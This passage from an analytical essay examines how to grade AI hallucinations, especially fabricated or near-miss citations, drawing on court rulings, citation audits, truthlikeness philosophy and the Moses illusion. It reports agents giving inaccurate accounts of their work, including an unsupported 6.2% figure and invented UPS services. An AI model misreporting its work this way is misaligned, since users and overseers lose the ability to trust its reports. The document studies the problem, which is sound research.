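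In their *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers rejected the word "mistake" and wrote that Claude had entirely fabricated the authors and title of an article that does not exist. They also disputed that the real article supported Chen, because it suggests margins from 10% to 50% and she had presented 25% as a settled standard. That second objection would have stood even if Claude had formatted the footnote perfectly.

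Van Keulen decided the matter on 23 May 2025 in the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination", so Anthropic lost the argument over what to call the error. But she found the problem less grave than it first appeared, because the article existed, the link worked and a person had found the source. She struck paragraph 9 and left the rest of the declaration in place, but noted that the error undermined the declaration's overall credibility. She also set the margin of error at about 11.3%, which meant five million records. The publishers wanted a 5% margin, which by Chen's formula would have required about 25.6 million.

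The publishers had wanted the same outcome as in *Kohls v. Ellison*, where a Minnesota court had excluded an expert's entire declaration four months earlier. That expert had used GPT-4o, and his declaration cited two papers that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) compare the two rulings in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* and conclude that a greater error brings a greater penalty.

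The comparison only partly supports grading by damage. A reader who clicked on the link in Chen's footnote would have lost nothing, whereas a reader of the Minnesota declaration could have wasted time searching for two papers that don't exist. But the Minnesota judge excluded the testimony "even if the propositions are substantively accurate", because fake citations in a sworn document had destroyed the expert's credibility. So the court punished an error that might not have misled anyone about the facts. A damage-based rule would cover this case only if graders counted lost trust as damage.

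### Grading without knowing the user

Kalai and colleagues object that harm depends on the question, the application and the user, and a grader often knows only the question. Reiter gives the example of describing a tourist attraction as "close" when it is 10 km away. A visitor with a car may find that accurate, but one on foot would face a two-hour walk.

A grader sometimes doesn't need to know who the user is, because different users would rank the errors in compatible ways. For the Transformer reference, a human reader would rather have a swapped number than an invented paper, and the two are equally bad for the program that downloads papers by number. The grader can therefore still rank the misspelt name as the least harmful error and the invented paper as the most harmful. The size of each penalty remains uncertain, and for a copy-editor who catches inventions but overlooks wrong digits,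 the swapped number could be worse than the invented paper.

The objection is strongest for a general chatbot, whose developer can't know what each user will do with an answer. The developer of a tool for consultation notes knows that a clinician will use them to treat a patient, and can ask clinicians which errors are critical.

### Cost and disagreement

Asking clinicians is expensive, and a developer can't save much by bringing them in late. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) built a set of 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public sources, and a physician supplied plausible diagnoses. The researchers concluded that hallucination measures lack validity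 and practical use when experts are absent from the early stages. Their study was about question answering, but severity labels probably need experts at least as much, since judging harm takes more knowledge than checking a fact.

Graders also disagree about the facts before they judge severity. OpenAI had people check claims that its grading model had extracted, and they agreed with the model 75% of the time on whether a claim was correct. Researchers who reviewed the disagreements found that the model, more often than the people, had correctly spotted an error. Reiter mentions readers who disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" had done most of the damage, because some took the word to mean two players and others three. Even the number of errors counted in a text can depend on how an annotator divides it up.

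Random disagreement weakens a severity penalty without reversing it. Suppose the penalty should be 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, but the grader mixes up the two labels 20% of the time. The average penalty is then 4.2 points for a major error and 1.8 for a minor one. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, but training would still push harder against major errors.

A grader's consistent mistakes are worse than its random ones, because averaging doesn't correct them. If the grader always treats a misplaced decimal point as a minor slip, an answer that recommends a tenfold overdose loses only one point every time. A flat penalty would penalize the overdose as much as any other error. A developer might therefore do better with two or three broad levels of harm and a short list of errors that always count as major, such as any wrong dose, than with a fine scale.

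### Harmless inventions

A harmless invention can still be evidence that a model tends to make things up. A model that adds a middle initial to Dr Weber's name without any basis may also invent a missing dose. The made-up initial doesn't harm the patient, but anyone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know about it.

Grading purely by damage would also encourage such inventions. If a wrong initial carries no penalty, the model should always guess, as it should on a test that scores only accuracy. Most gaps in a model's knowledge are trivial. If 98 of every 100 are details like initials and two are doses, training would encourage unfounded answers in 98 cases and discourage them in two. Che and colleagues found that penalties on hard questions also stopped a small model from answering easy ones. A habit of guessing initials might similarly spread to doses.

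A supporter of grading by damage can reply by setting a minimum penalty for every false statement, to discourage bluffing, and increasing it according to the harm a particular bluff can do. In the earlier example, the wrong initial gets a penalty of 1 and the wrong dose gets 9.

An evaluator doesn't need a single number and could report the two separately. Van Keulen did something similar with Chen's declaration. She struck the one paragraph that relied on the false citation, then trusted the remaining paragraphs less because the error suggested that the lawyers hadn't checked them carefully.

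## Whether near misses and fabrications can be told apart

In Chen's footnote, a working link showed which article the lawyers had meant to cite. Most false references have no such clue, so a grader has to work out whether the wrong details refer to a real paper. Only the flat penalty makes this step unnecessary. A lighter penalty for near misses requires it, and the other two rules depend on it in part, because readers are more likely to recover from an error if there is a real paper to find.

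Citations are useful for testing the distinction because databases list most published papers, and a program can compare each reference with millions of real ones.

### A score out of 100

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557 citations. The models worked without web search, and the study left out the strongest ones available. A program then looked for each citation in three databases and scored its resemblance to the records it found:

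score = 60 × title match + 20 × author match + 20 × year match.

Each match score ranges from 0 to 1. For titles, the score is the number of distinct words that appear in both titles, divided by the number that appear in either.

A score of 80 or more counts as a confirmed real paper, and 40,529 citations reached it. Naser calls the other 29,028 hallucinated and sorts them into four bands:

| Score | Naser's label | Share of unconfirmed citations |
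|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss: a corrupted version of a real title | 31% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera: loosely inspired by real work | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication: no detectable resemblance | 6.0% |

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. By these figures, fabrications make up about 2.5% of the citations.

The largest band contains few hallucinations in the ordinary sense. Another model searched the web for 75 citations from this band and found that 71 were real. So more than half of the "hallucinated" citations probably refer to real papers that the program could not match closely enough. Of the "hallucinated" citations outside this band, about 74% are near misses and about 14% are fabrications.

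Those shares depend on the formula, which has some odd results. A matching author and year earn 40 points whatever the title is. An invented title then needs only ten more points to count as a near miss, which it gets if it shares a sixth of its words with a real title. It can never count as a fabrication, because its score cannot fall below 30.

The formula can also confirm a reference whose authors are invented. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists false references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One credits a real 2024 paper about a web-browsing program, WebVoyager, to "John Doe and Jane Smith". The reference has the right title and year, so it would score 80 and count as confirmed.

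The table applies the published weights to that reference and four made-up ones:

| Reference | Closest real paper | Title + authors + year | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WebVoyager", with its full title, by John Doe and Jane Smith | The same title, by other people | 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 | Confirmed |
| Right title and authors, wrong year | The paper intended | 60 + 20 + 0 = 80 | Confirmed |
| "Deep Learning for Medical Image Diagnosis", invented authors | "Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation", same year | 43 + 0 + 20 = 63 | Near miss |
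| "BERT", right authors and year | "BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" | 7 + 20 + 20 = 47 | Distant chimera |
| "Sequence Transduction by Attention Alone", right authors and year | "Attention Is All You Need" | 7 + 20 + 20 = 47 | Distant chimera |

"BERT", an ordinary short name for a famous paper, gets the same score as an invented title. A reference with the wrong year is a clear near miss, but it doesn't appear among the errors.

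### Moving the cut-off

Naser also reports what happens if every citation that scores 65 or more counts as real. The overall hallucination rate falls from 42% to 17%, and some models change places. In this selection of six, rank 1 is the lowest rate among the ten models:

| Model | Rate, cut-off 80 | Rank | Rate, cut-off 65 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
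| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 9 | 18.0% | 6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

The worst model hallucinates five times as often as the best with the higher cut-off, and about 2.6 times as often with the lower one. A developer choosing between GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick would pick GPT-5-nano with the higher cut-off and Maverick with the lower one.

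Naser plays down these changes, writing that only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano moved by more than one place, but the study's figures show that Maverick moved two places and Scout three. Naser also suggests that Kimi fell to last because unusually many of its citations scored between 65 and 79, but about half of its unconfirmed citations did, compared with 58% for all the models together. Kimi therefore gained less than most from the lower cut-off.

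The web check supports a cut-off of 65, since nearly all the citations just above it were real. But a citation counted as real if the paper existed, even if the title was garbled or the authors were wrong. Many such references count as hallucinations under the higher cut-off and as correct under the lower one. To penalise them separately, a designer would need to know which details are wrong, which a single total does not show.

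### A hundred false citations

Naser sees distortion, but Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that models "default to invention". Ansari classified 100 false citations from 53 papers, all listed by Shmatko and colleagues. Of these, 66 were total fabrications, with no overlap with any real work, and 27 mixed real and false details. Another four had a valid identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that doesn't exist.

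Much of the disagreement could come from sampling. Naser collected everything the models wrote. Ansari's citations had already passed through authors, who may have corrected some errors, and then through software that flags references it cannot find. Near misses are easier for authors to correct and for software to find, so fewer of them may have ended up in Ansari's sample.

Suppose models write 80 near misses and 20 fabrications. Authors and software together remove 90% of the near misses, because a search brings up the real paper, but only 20% of the fabrications. Eight near misses and 16 fabrications remain, so fabrications make up two thirds of the surviving errors but only one fifth of the original ones. The removal rates are invented, but the example shows that both studies could be right about the same models.

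The two studies also define their categories differently, and many references could be classed as either near misses or fabrications. One reference on the list credits "Efficient 3D Gaussian splatting for real-time neural rendering" to Kerbl, Müller and Favaro in 2022. Shmatko and colleagues note that it loosely matches a real article, sharing one author and part of the title. The article is presumably "3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering" (2023), by Kerbl and others. Naser's formula would give the reference about 40 points, making it a distant chimera. With the right year, it would score about 60 and count as a near miss.

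Another reference mixes details from two real papers. It has the title of the DeepFM paper, which presents a method for predicting what people will click on, but the authors, year and venue come from a well-known paper about training neural networks. The reference appears in a paper about recommendation systems, so the writers probably meant to cite DeepFM, but a grader who saw only the reference would have to guess which paper they meant.

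Ansari's other main finding is that all 100 citations had several faults. This is less striking because the coding procedure gave each citation both a primary and a secondary category. In 63 cases the secondary category was a plausible but nonexistent title, a fault that almost any convincing fabrication would have. The categories also conflict. A total fabrication is supposed to have a false identifier, yet Ansari describes one whose arXiv number leads to a real paper. Ansari coded the citations alone and acknowledges that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous.

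*HALLMARK* (2026) also classifies some of the same material, with different results. It sorts 72 false citations from Shmatko and colleagues' list and two other collections, and 57 of them each fit a single type. Forty are plausible fabrications and only five are near-miss titles, though another 15 or so have a wrong venue, swapped authors or a title spliced from real ones. The high share of fabrications agrees with Ansari's result but is not independent support for it, because the samples overlap and both consist of errors that somebody caught in finished papers.

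### Separating slips from inventions

Some researchers classify references by rule instead of by score, and their rules differ a great deal. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no source matches all its essential details, including the year and identifier, but ignores minor formatting differences. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses one code for every false title, whether the model changed a word or invented the whole title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines research on computing education, uses a much stricter definition, under which a reference is hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and some of its details are provably false. An incomplete reference to a recognisable paper does not count as a hallucination.

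Two very large audits of published papers simplify the problem by asking mainly whether the title exists. Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the first as a letter to *The Lancet* in 2026. They checked 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the identifier used by the main database of medical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

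1. A program retrieved the record that belonged to the identifier and compared it with the reference.
2. If the two disagreed, and filters for false alarms did not explain why, the researchers searched for the title in four databases.
3. If no database had the title, they called the reference fabricated.
4. If the title existed but belonged to a different identifier, they called it a reference error.

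Short names such as "BERT" would cause trouble at the third step. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the researchers used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as informally abbreviated titles. They counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91%, which implies that about 360 of those references were not fabricated. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter reporting the analysis lacked considerable detail about its methods.

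The other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central and two other collections. It checks only titles and tolerates irregular spelling and formatting. Some real references still go unmatched because the software misread the title or the source is obscure. References also went unmatched before language models, so Zhao and colleagues subtract the earlier rate. If 1.2% of references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.6% in 2025, for instance, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to hallucination. Their actual estimates for August 2025 range from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology repository, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. They project about 147,000 hallucinated references for the whole of 2025.

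Subtraction is a sensible way to measure a trend, but it gives only a total and does not identify which references are false. It therefore cannot supply a training reward, which requires a verdict on each answer. It also assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant. If writers who use language models garble more real titles beyond recognition, the excess will include those near misses.

The table shows how three of these rules would treat the wrong answers to the Transformer question, if each came with the right year and the number were a DOI:

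| Answer | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues | *CiteAudit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt author | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |
| Swapped number | Reference error | Accept | Hallucinated |
| Invented title | Fabricated | No match | Hallucinated |
| Invented paper | Fabricated | No match | Hallucinated |

The *Lancet* rule comes closest to separating near misses from fabrications, and it handles the swapped number well. None of the three separates the invented title from the invented paper, although the invented title may be a garbled version of the right reference. Authors' names help only modestly with such cases. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher, so a nonexistent title often comes with a real person's name.

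Programs that check references one at a time also make many errors in the simpler task of separating good references from bad. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such programs on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 with problems. A developer who used either program to assign rewards would penalize many correct citations.

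### Closeness depends on the description

Better databases would reduce these mistakes, but they would not settle how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Philosophers call closeness to the truth *truthlikeness*. They became interested in it because science seems to progress from one false theory to another that is less wrong. In 1974, David Miller argued that our ranking of false statements by truthlikeness can depend on the language we use to express them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Truthlikeness* discusses his argument and the replies to it.

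In Miller's example, today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast was for a cold, rainy and windy day, and another was for a cold, dry and still one. The first forecast has one error and the second has three, so the first seems closer to the truth.

Now suppose some people keep the word "hot" but use two other words instead of "rainy" and "windy". A day is *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

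| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First forecast | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second forecast | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In their language, the first forecast is wrong about all three features (hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan), while the second is wrong only about the heat. The order has reversed, although the forecasts and the weather are the same. We can define "Minnesotan" in terms of "hot" and "rainy", but speakers of the other language can just as easily define "rainy" in terms of "hot" and "Minnesotan", so the definitions don't show which order is right.

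One reply is that some descriptions fit the world better than others. Rain is a single physical process, whereas Minnesotan weather combines hot wet days with cold dry ones that have little in common. This seems right about the weather, but references can have two equally natural descriptions. The Transformer paper appeared on arXiv in June 2017 and at a conference that December. Suppose one model gives June 2016 and December 2017, and another gives June 2016 and December 2016. If the grader compares the two dates, the first model makes one error and the second makes two. If the grader compares the arXiv date and the delay before the conference, the first model gets both wrong, while the second gets the six-month delay right.

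Another reply is that Miller's argument proves too much. Scientists constantly rely on judgements of similarity, such as that a measurement is accurate or that a system has barely changed, and one can construct awkward languages for those judgements too. If the argument does not make us give up accuracy in general, it should not make us give up truthlikeness. This reply fairly defends the idea that some errors are closer to the truth than others, but it gives a grader no way to choose between descriptions.

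Other philosophers accept that the choice of measure depends on one's purposes, which is the most useful reply for grading. A reader who wants to find a paper needs a title that works in a search, so the grader can give the title the most weight. To settle who had an idea first, a reader needs the arXiv date. Closeness then measures how useful the answer is for a given task, so the designer has to state the task.

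Miller's argument affects scales like Naser's much more than it affects the two audits, because whether a paper with a given title exists doesn't depend on the choice of vocabulary. Vocabulary does matter when a grader asks which real paper a false reference resembles.

### Imperfect recall or no memory

The two errors might have different causes even when the outputs look alike. A model might produce near misses when it has partly memorized a reference and fabrications when it has memorized none. Developers would then have good reason to treat the two errors differently, since better recall could fix only the near misses.

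The rewording test from Kim and colleagues, described earlier, is relevant to part of this idea. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if the model answers at least one version of the question correctly, and a *confabulation* if it gives a confident wrong answer to every version. The term "semantic illusion" comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah.

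Researchers tested this with two small models on short factual questions. About 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Adding an instruction that invited the model to answer "I don't know" reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressions of uncertainty from 2% to 32%. So in most cases where the model apparently lacked the knowledge, it could be prompted to express uncertainty.

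The distinction also predicts which remedies work. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but less than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The methods used only the original questions, so the way Kim and colleagues applied the labels does not by itself guarantee this result. The difference in correction rates is good evidence that the two types of error have different causes.

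But a single right answer among many attempts could also be luck. If a model had no memory of the answer and guessed at random among 20 plausible ones, it would be right at least once in 30 independent attempts about 79% of the time. Kim and colleagues' test would then classify its error as a semantic illusion. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the reworded questions produced the right answer, about the rate expected from guessing among six or seven options. Guessing could explain some cases, though probably not all.

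Using identifiers would make the test results much easier to interpret. The Transformer paper's arXiv number is 1706.03762, so arXiv received at least 3,762 papers in June 2017. Even a model that knew the month would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the number in 30 attempts, so if the number appeared even once, the model almost certainly remembered it.

Kim and colleagues also do not measure how close the wrong answers are to the right ones, so their evidence for two causes doesn't link either cause to near misses or fabrications.

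Naser sent each request for references to the same model three times. Of the citations that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in two or three. Similarly, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced. Naser infers that models retrieve real citations from memory, so they come out the same each time, and make up false ones afresh. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of four Llama models that is consistent with this inference. In that study, citations changed substantially from one turn of a conversation to the next, although the topic stayed the same.

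Recurrence is therefore a useful sign that a citation is real. It is much weaker evidence of what caused a false one, because a half-remembered title can also vary between runs. If a model cites Vaswani's paper as "Attention Is Everything" in one run and "All You Need Is Attention" in the next, neither version recurs, yet both come from a memory of the same paper. The varying citations in Naser's study probably include many like this, since many of the unconfirmed ones resembled real papers.

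A false citation can also recur if the model has learned it. Ansari suggests that this happened with one of the NeurIPS references, because an earlier preprint cited the same invented paper. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper share a subject and the unusual name NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an earlier draft, and the authors may have copied their own mistake. Still, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent papers that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them, and future models may train on those citations.

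Another pattern in Naser's data fits the idea that memory matters. The hallucination rate was 74% for requests for recent papers and 55% for requests for foundational ones, which appear more often in training text. (Both rates are above the overall 42%, presumably because the total includes requests that supplied a list of papers to choose from.) If near misses come from weak memories and fabrications from missing ones, near misses should also make up a larger share of the errors on foundational requests. Naser reports the split between near misses and fabrications by model but not by type of request, so the paper doesn't show whether they do.

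Distant chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's unconfirmed citations and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly all the other models. Naser suspects that the newer OpenAI models hallucinate through a different mechanism, but the formula would give the same result if those models shortened titles more often, since a citation with the title "BERT" and the right authors and year also counts as a distant chimera.

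The cause of a bad citation is even harder to determine in a published paper. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley gives the example of a real dental study cited with a broken DOI. The error could have come from a language model, a typing mistake, or software that misread the page. Morley, whose company sells citation checks, describes the line from real to fake as "a blurry continuum".

Experiments on the models themselves could better distinguish near misses from fabrications. Researchers could ask a model for the same reference many times and group the answers by the paper they seem to refer to, ignoring differences in wording. If near misses come from memory, a model that garbles the Transformer paper's title should still repeatedly give Vaswani as an author and 2017 as the year. Fabricated references should name unrelated authors and different years from one answer to the next.

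Such an experiment needs to allow for coincidence, because a made-up title on a crowded subject will resemble some real paper by chance. A researcher could ask the model for papers published after its training data ends, which it cannot have memorized. If 10% of its answers still counted as near misses, a similar rate on older papers would not be evidence of memory, but a rate of 40% would.

The most direct evidence would come from controlling what the model learns. A researcher could write several thousand imaginary references, include some in the training text once, some ten times and some a hundred times, leave the rest out, and then ask the model for all of them. If near misses and fabrications have different causes, fabrications would be most common for references the model had never seen, and near misses for those it had seen only a few times. If near misses were just as common for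 the references left out of training, their resemblance to the correct references would not come from memory.

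## Whether people and automated judges let near misses through

A grader who knows exactly what counts as a near miss can still let one through, either by not noticing the error or by deciding that it doesn't matter. Someone who reads a reference to the Transformer paper without looking up its number will accept the swapped number. Most people would notice the misspelling "Vashani" but consider it unimportant.

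Two graders may give an answer the same grade, one because they missed an error and the other because they forgave it. An evaluator can tell them apart by pointing out the error and asking each to grade the answer again, since only the grader who missed it will lower the grade. Graders who miss errors need more time, a correct answer to compare against, or a program that looks things up, while those who forgive errors need clearer instructions about which errors count.

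### The Moses illusion

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues use "semantic illusion" for a model's own errors, but in the original illusion a reader overlooks someone else's error.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments. In the first, people answered four such questions after a warning that some might be unanswerable, and they gave the tempting answer 52.3% of the time. In the second, people judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, and missed 26.5% of the errors. In the third, which tried other names, people missed the error more often when the name was closer in meaning to "Noah", and names with no connection to the story,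 such as Nixon, eliminated the illusion.

Accounts of the third experiment disagree about its exact rates, but later work found the same pattern. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists results from two decades of these experiments. Van Oostendorp and de Mul, van Oostendorp and Kok, and van Jaarsveld and colleagues all asked people to judge statements containing either a close substitute for the right word or a more distant one:

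| Study | Close substitutes missed | Distant substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul, 1990 | 29% | 16% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok, 1990 | 30% | 17% |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 1997 | About 25% | About 10% |

Van Oostendorp and Kok also had some people memorise pairs that linked each wrong name to other words in its sentence. Misses then rose to 44% for close names and 32% for distant ones. So people can miss an error because it fits its surroundings, even if it is not especially close to the truth. They might miss an invented paper on the right subject by a well-known author for the same reason.

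People might also notice the wrong name and answer "two" anyway, to be helpful. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some people to object to distorted questions and others to ignore the distortion and answer the question as intended. If people normally notice the error, objecting should be easier, because ignoring it takes an extra step. But in the first experiment, people told to object responded correctly only 42% to 62% of the time, compared with about 76% for those told to ignore distortions, and they took longer. People therefore probably missed most of the errors they let through, rather than noticing and forgiving them.

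Speckmann and Unkelbach reached the same conclusion by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Their 98 students still gave the tempting answer to 49% of the distorted questions. In a second experiment with 200 people online, the rate was 52% even when the researchers counted only questions whose key fact the person could supply afterwards.

### Making people look harder

Financial incentives did little to help. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 30 cents for each right answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. Over two experiments with 613 students, the share of tempting answers was 45% without payments and 39% with them. The number of correct answers barely changed, because the payments mainly led students to choose "don't know" more often.

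Drawing attention to the wrong word worked much better. In a 1988 experiment that Büttner lists, Brédart and Modolo used sentences that began with "It was". People missed 9% of the errors when the wrong name came in that phrase, as in "It was Moses who took two animals", and 34% when another part of the sentence came there. A grader told to check the year, the authors and the title separately should therefore catch more errors than one told only to check the reference.

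Some other remedies make people more suspicious in general. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed questions in a hard-to-read font. People caught more distortions but gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question. A grader affected in the same way would reject more near misses and more correct answers.

People often accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean even when they know the Pacific is larger, an error known as the Moses illusion. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested people on errors in their own fields, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise also weakens the illusion.

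But these experiments are about facts people already know. Hardly anyone knows the Transformer paper's arXiv number, so even a careful reader has no memory to compare the swapped number with. Attention and expertise can help readers catch a misspelt name or a wrong year, but they have to look up an identifier to find out that it is wrong.

### People checking a model's work

In April 2026, Pang and colleagues ran a similar test on short descriptions of photographs. Each false description had one wrong word. Volunteers had 15 seconds to find it, or move on if they thought the description was correct. Since they were looking for errors, a volunteer who passed over one had probably missed it.

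Forty volunteers gave 4,470 responses, five for each description. The researchers sorted the errors into obvious ones, which nearly everyone found, and elusive ones, which most people missed or were slow to find. They left out errors that three of the five people found quickly. The final set has 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 correct descriptions, so 38% of the errors are elusive.

That share is a poor guide to everyday use. The time limit probably raised it, because someone who relies on a description can look at the picture for longer. But most readers aren't searching for a wrong word, so they may miss errors that the volunteers caught.

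Pang and colleagues describe the obvious errors as mainly invented objects and clear mismatches, and the elusive ones as wrong materials, attributes or positions. This fits the pattern in the Moses experiments, but Pang and colleagues did not measure how close each wrong word was to the right one.

People also miss errors in longer pieces of work. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two outside annotators judge each of 106 recordings of an AI agent carrying out tasks on websites. The annotators judged each recording first on their own and then after reading an automated verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed about 17% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure.

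One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car that was not the cheapest in the results. An annotator who had trusted the agent's process wrote that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". In another task, the same annotator had accepted a list of services at UPS pickup points because they sounded normal, but none of them appeared in the screenshots.

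The annotators may sometimes have deferred to the verifier, since 33 of the 34 changes moved towards its verdict. A separate check doesn't have this problem. An expert reviewed 30 recordings that an older benchmark's annotators had all marked as successes, and judged that eight had failed. One task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had picked a mattress advertisement with a screenshot from a phone.

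### What automated judges overlook

Developers often use a language model as the grader, or *judge*, because it is cheaper than a person. *MedHallu* started with 10,000 medical questions and used a model to write a false answer to each. Three other models then judged whether the false answer or the true one was more accurate. A false answer counts as hard if all three chose it.

The hard answers were closer in meaning to the truth than the easy ones. When no false answer could fool any of the three models, the researchers kept the one most similar to the truth and labelled it easy. This would tend to make the easy answers look closer to the truth, which makes the finding more convincing.

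The best detector scored an F1 of only 0.625 on the hard answers. If half of those answers were false, calling every one false would have scored 0.667. The detectors tested were models from early 2025, and current ones may do better. The test also doesn't compare near misses with fabrications. About 76% of its false answers misread the question, and only 0.5% invent evidence.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) runs a similar test on reward models. For each of 475 factual prompts, a reward model scores four answers, only one of which is accurate. Some of the errors arose naturally, and others came from models told to make subtle mistakes. Random scoring would pick the accurate answer 25% of the time. The top models in the published ranking picked it between 67.4% and 87.2% of the time.

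Those scores may be too high. Two language models labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which the models agreed. An answer was dropped if only one model caught its error, and it could enter the test as accurate if both missed it. The subtlest errors were therefore the least likely to appear among the answers labelled inaccurate, although the researchers checked some examples by hand.

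Automated detectors can also respond to expressed doubt rather than to error. Those that Kim and colleagues tested flagged answers more often when the model expressed doubt than when it was confidently wrong, so they are less likely to flag a near miss stated without hesitation.

### Giving the judge something to check against

A judge can catch small errors if it has the right evidence. In Rosset and colleagues' study, one agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. The abstract of the model's paper gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard measure. The agent had opened the page but reported 6.2%. The researchers' verifier caught the discrepancy, which they thought people would probably miss. The verifier finds the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and scores the work twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots. If the two scores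 differ, the agent may have made a claim without evidence.

The researchers compared their verifier with two older ones on 140 recordings that their own experts had labelled. They also ran the older verifiers with the newer model that theirs used, GPT-5.2:

| Verifier | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
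| WebJudge, original model | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Rosset and colleagues | 1% | 32% |

The stronger model made the older verifiers accept fewer failures but reject many more successes, much as the hard-to-read font made people more suspicious. The new verifier accepted fewer failures than either older one, and it rejected fewer successes than they did with the stronger model. Some of its 32% may not be mistakes, since the outside annotators often changed a label from success to failure after reading the verifier's reasons.

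To grade a citation, a judge has to read the source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models 950 difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, with follow-up questions after each. For all but the programming questions, a judge checked whether each cited source existed and then whether it supported the claim. In one example, a model correctly identified the SimpleQA paper but cited it for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the test requires answers that don't change over time. A grader that checks only whether the reference is real would pass this claim, and so might someone who knows that SimpleQA contains factual questions.

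The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was right, but on only 87.9% about whether it supported the claim. An older method that reads search-result snippets instead of full documents agreed on 94.0% and 81.8%. The comparison covers only about 120 claims, so a six-point gap is about seven claims. Even so, the two annotators took around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. Raters who compare hundreds of answers a day are unlikely to read that carefully. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the study, hallucinated in about 30% of its claims even with web search.

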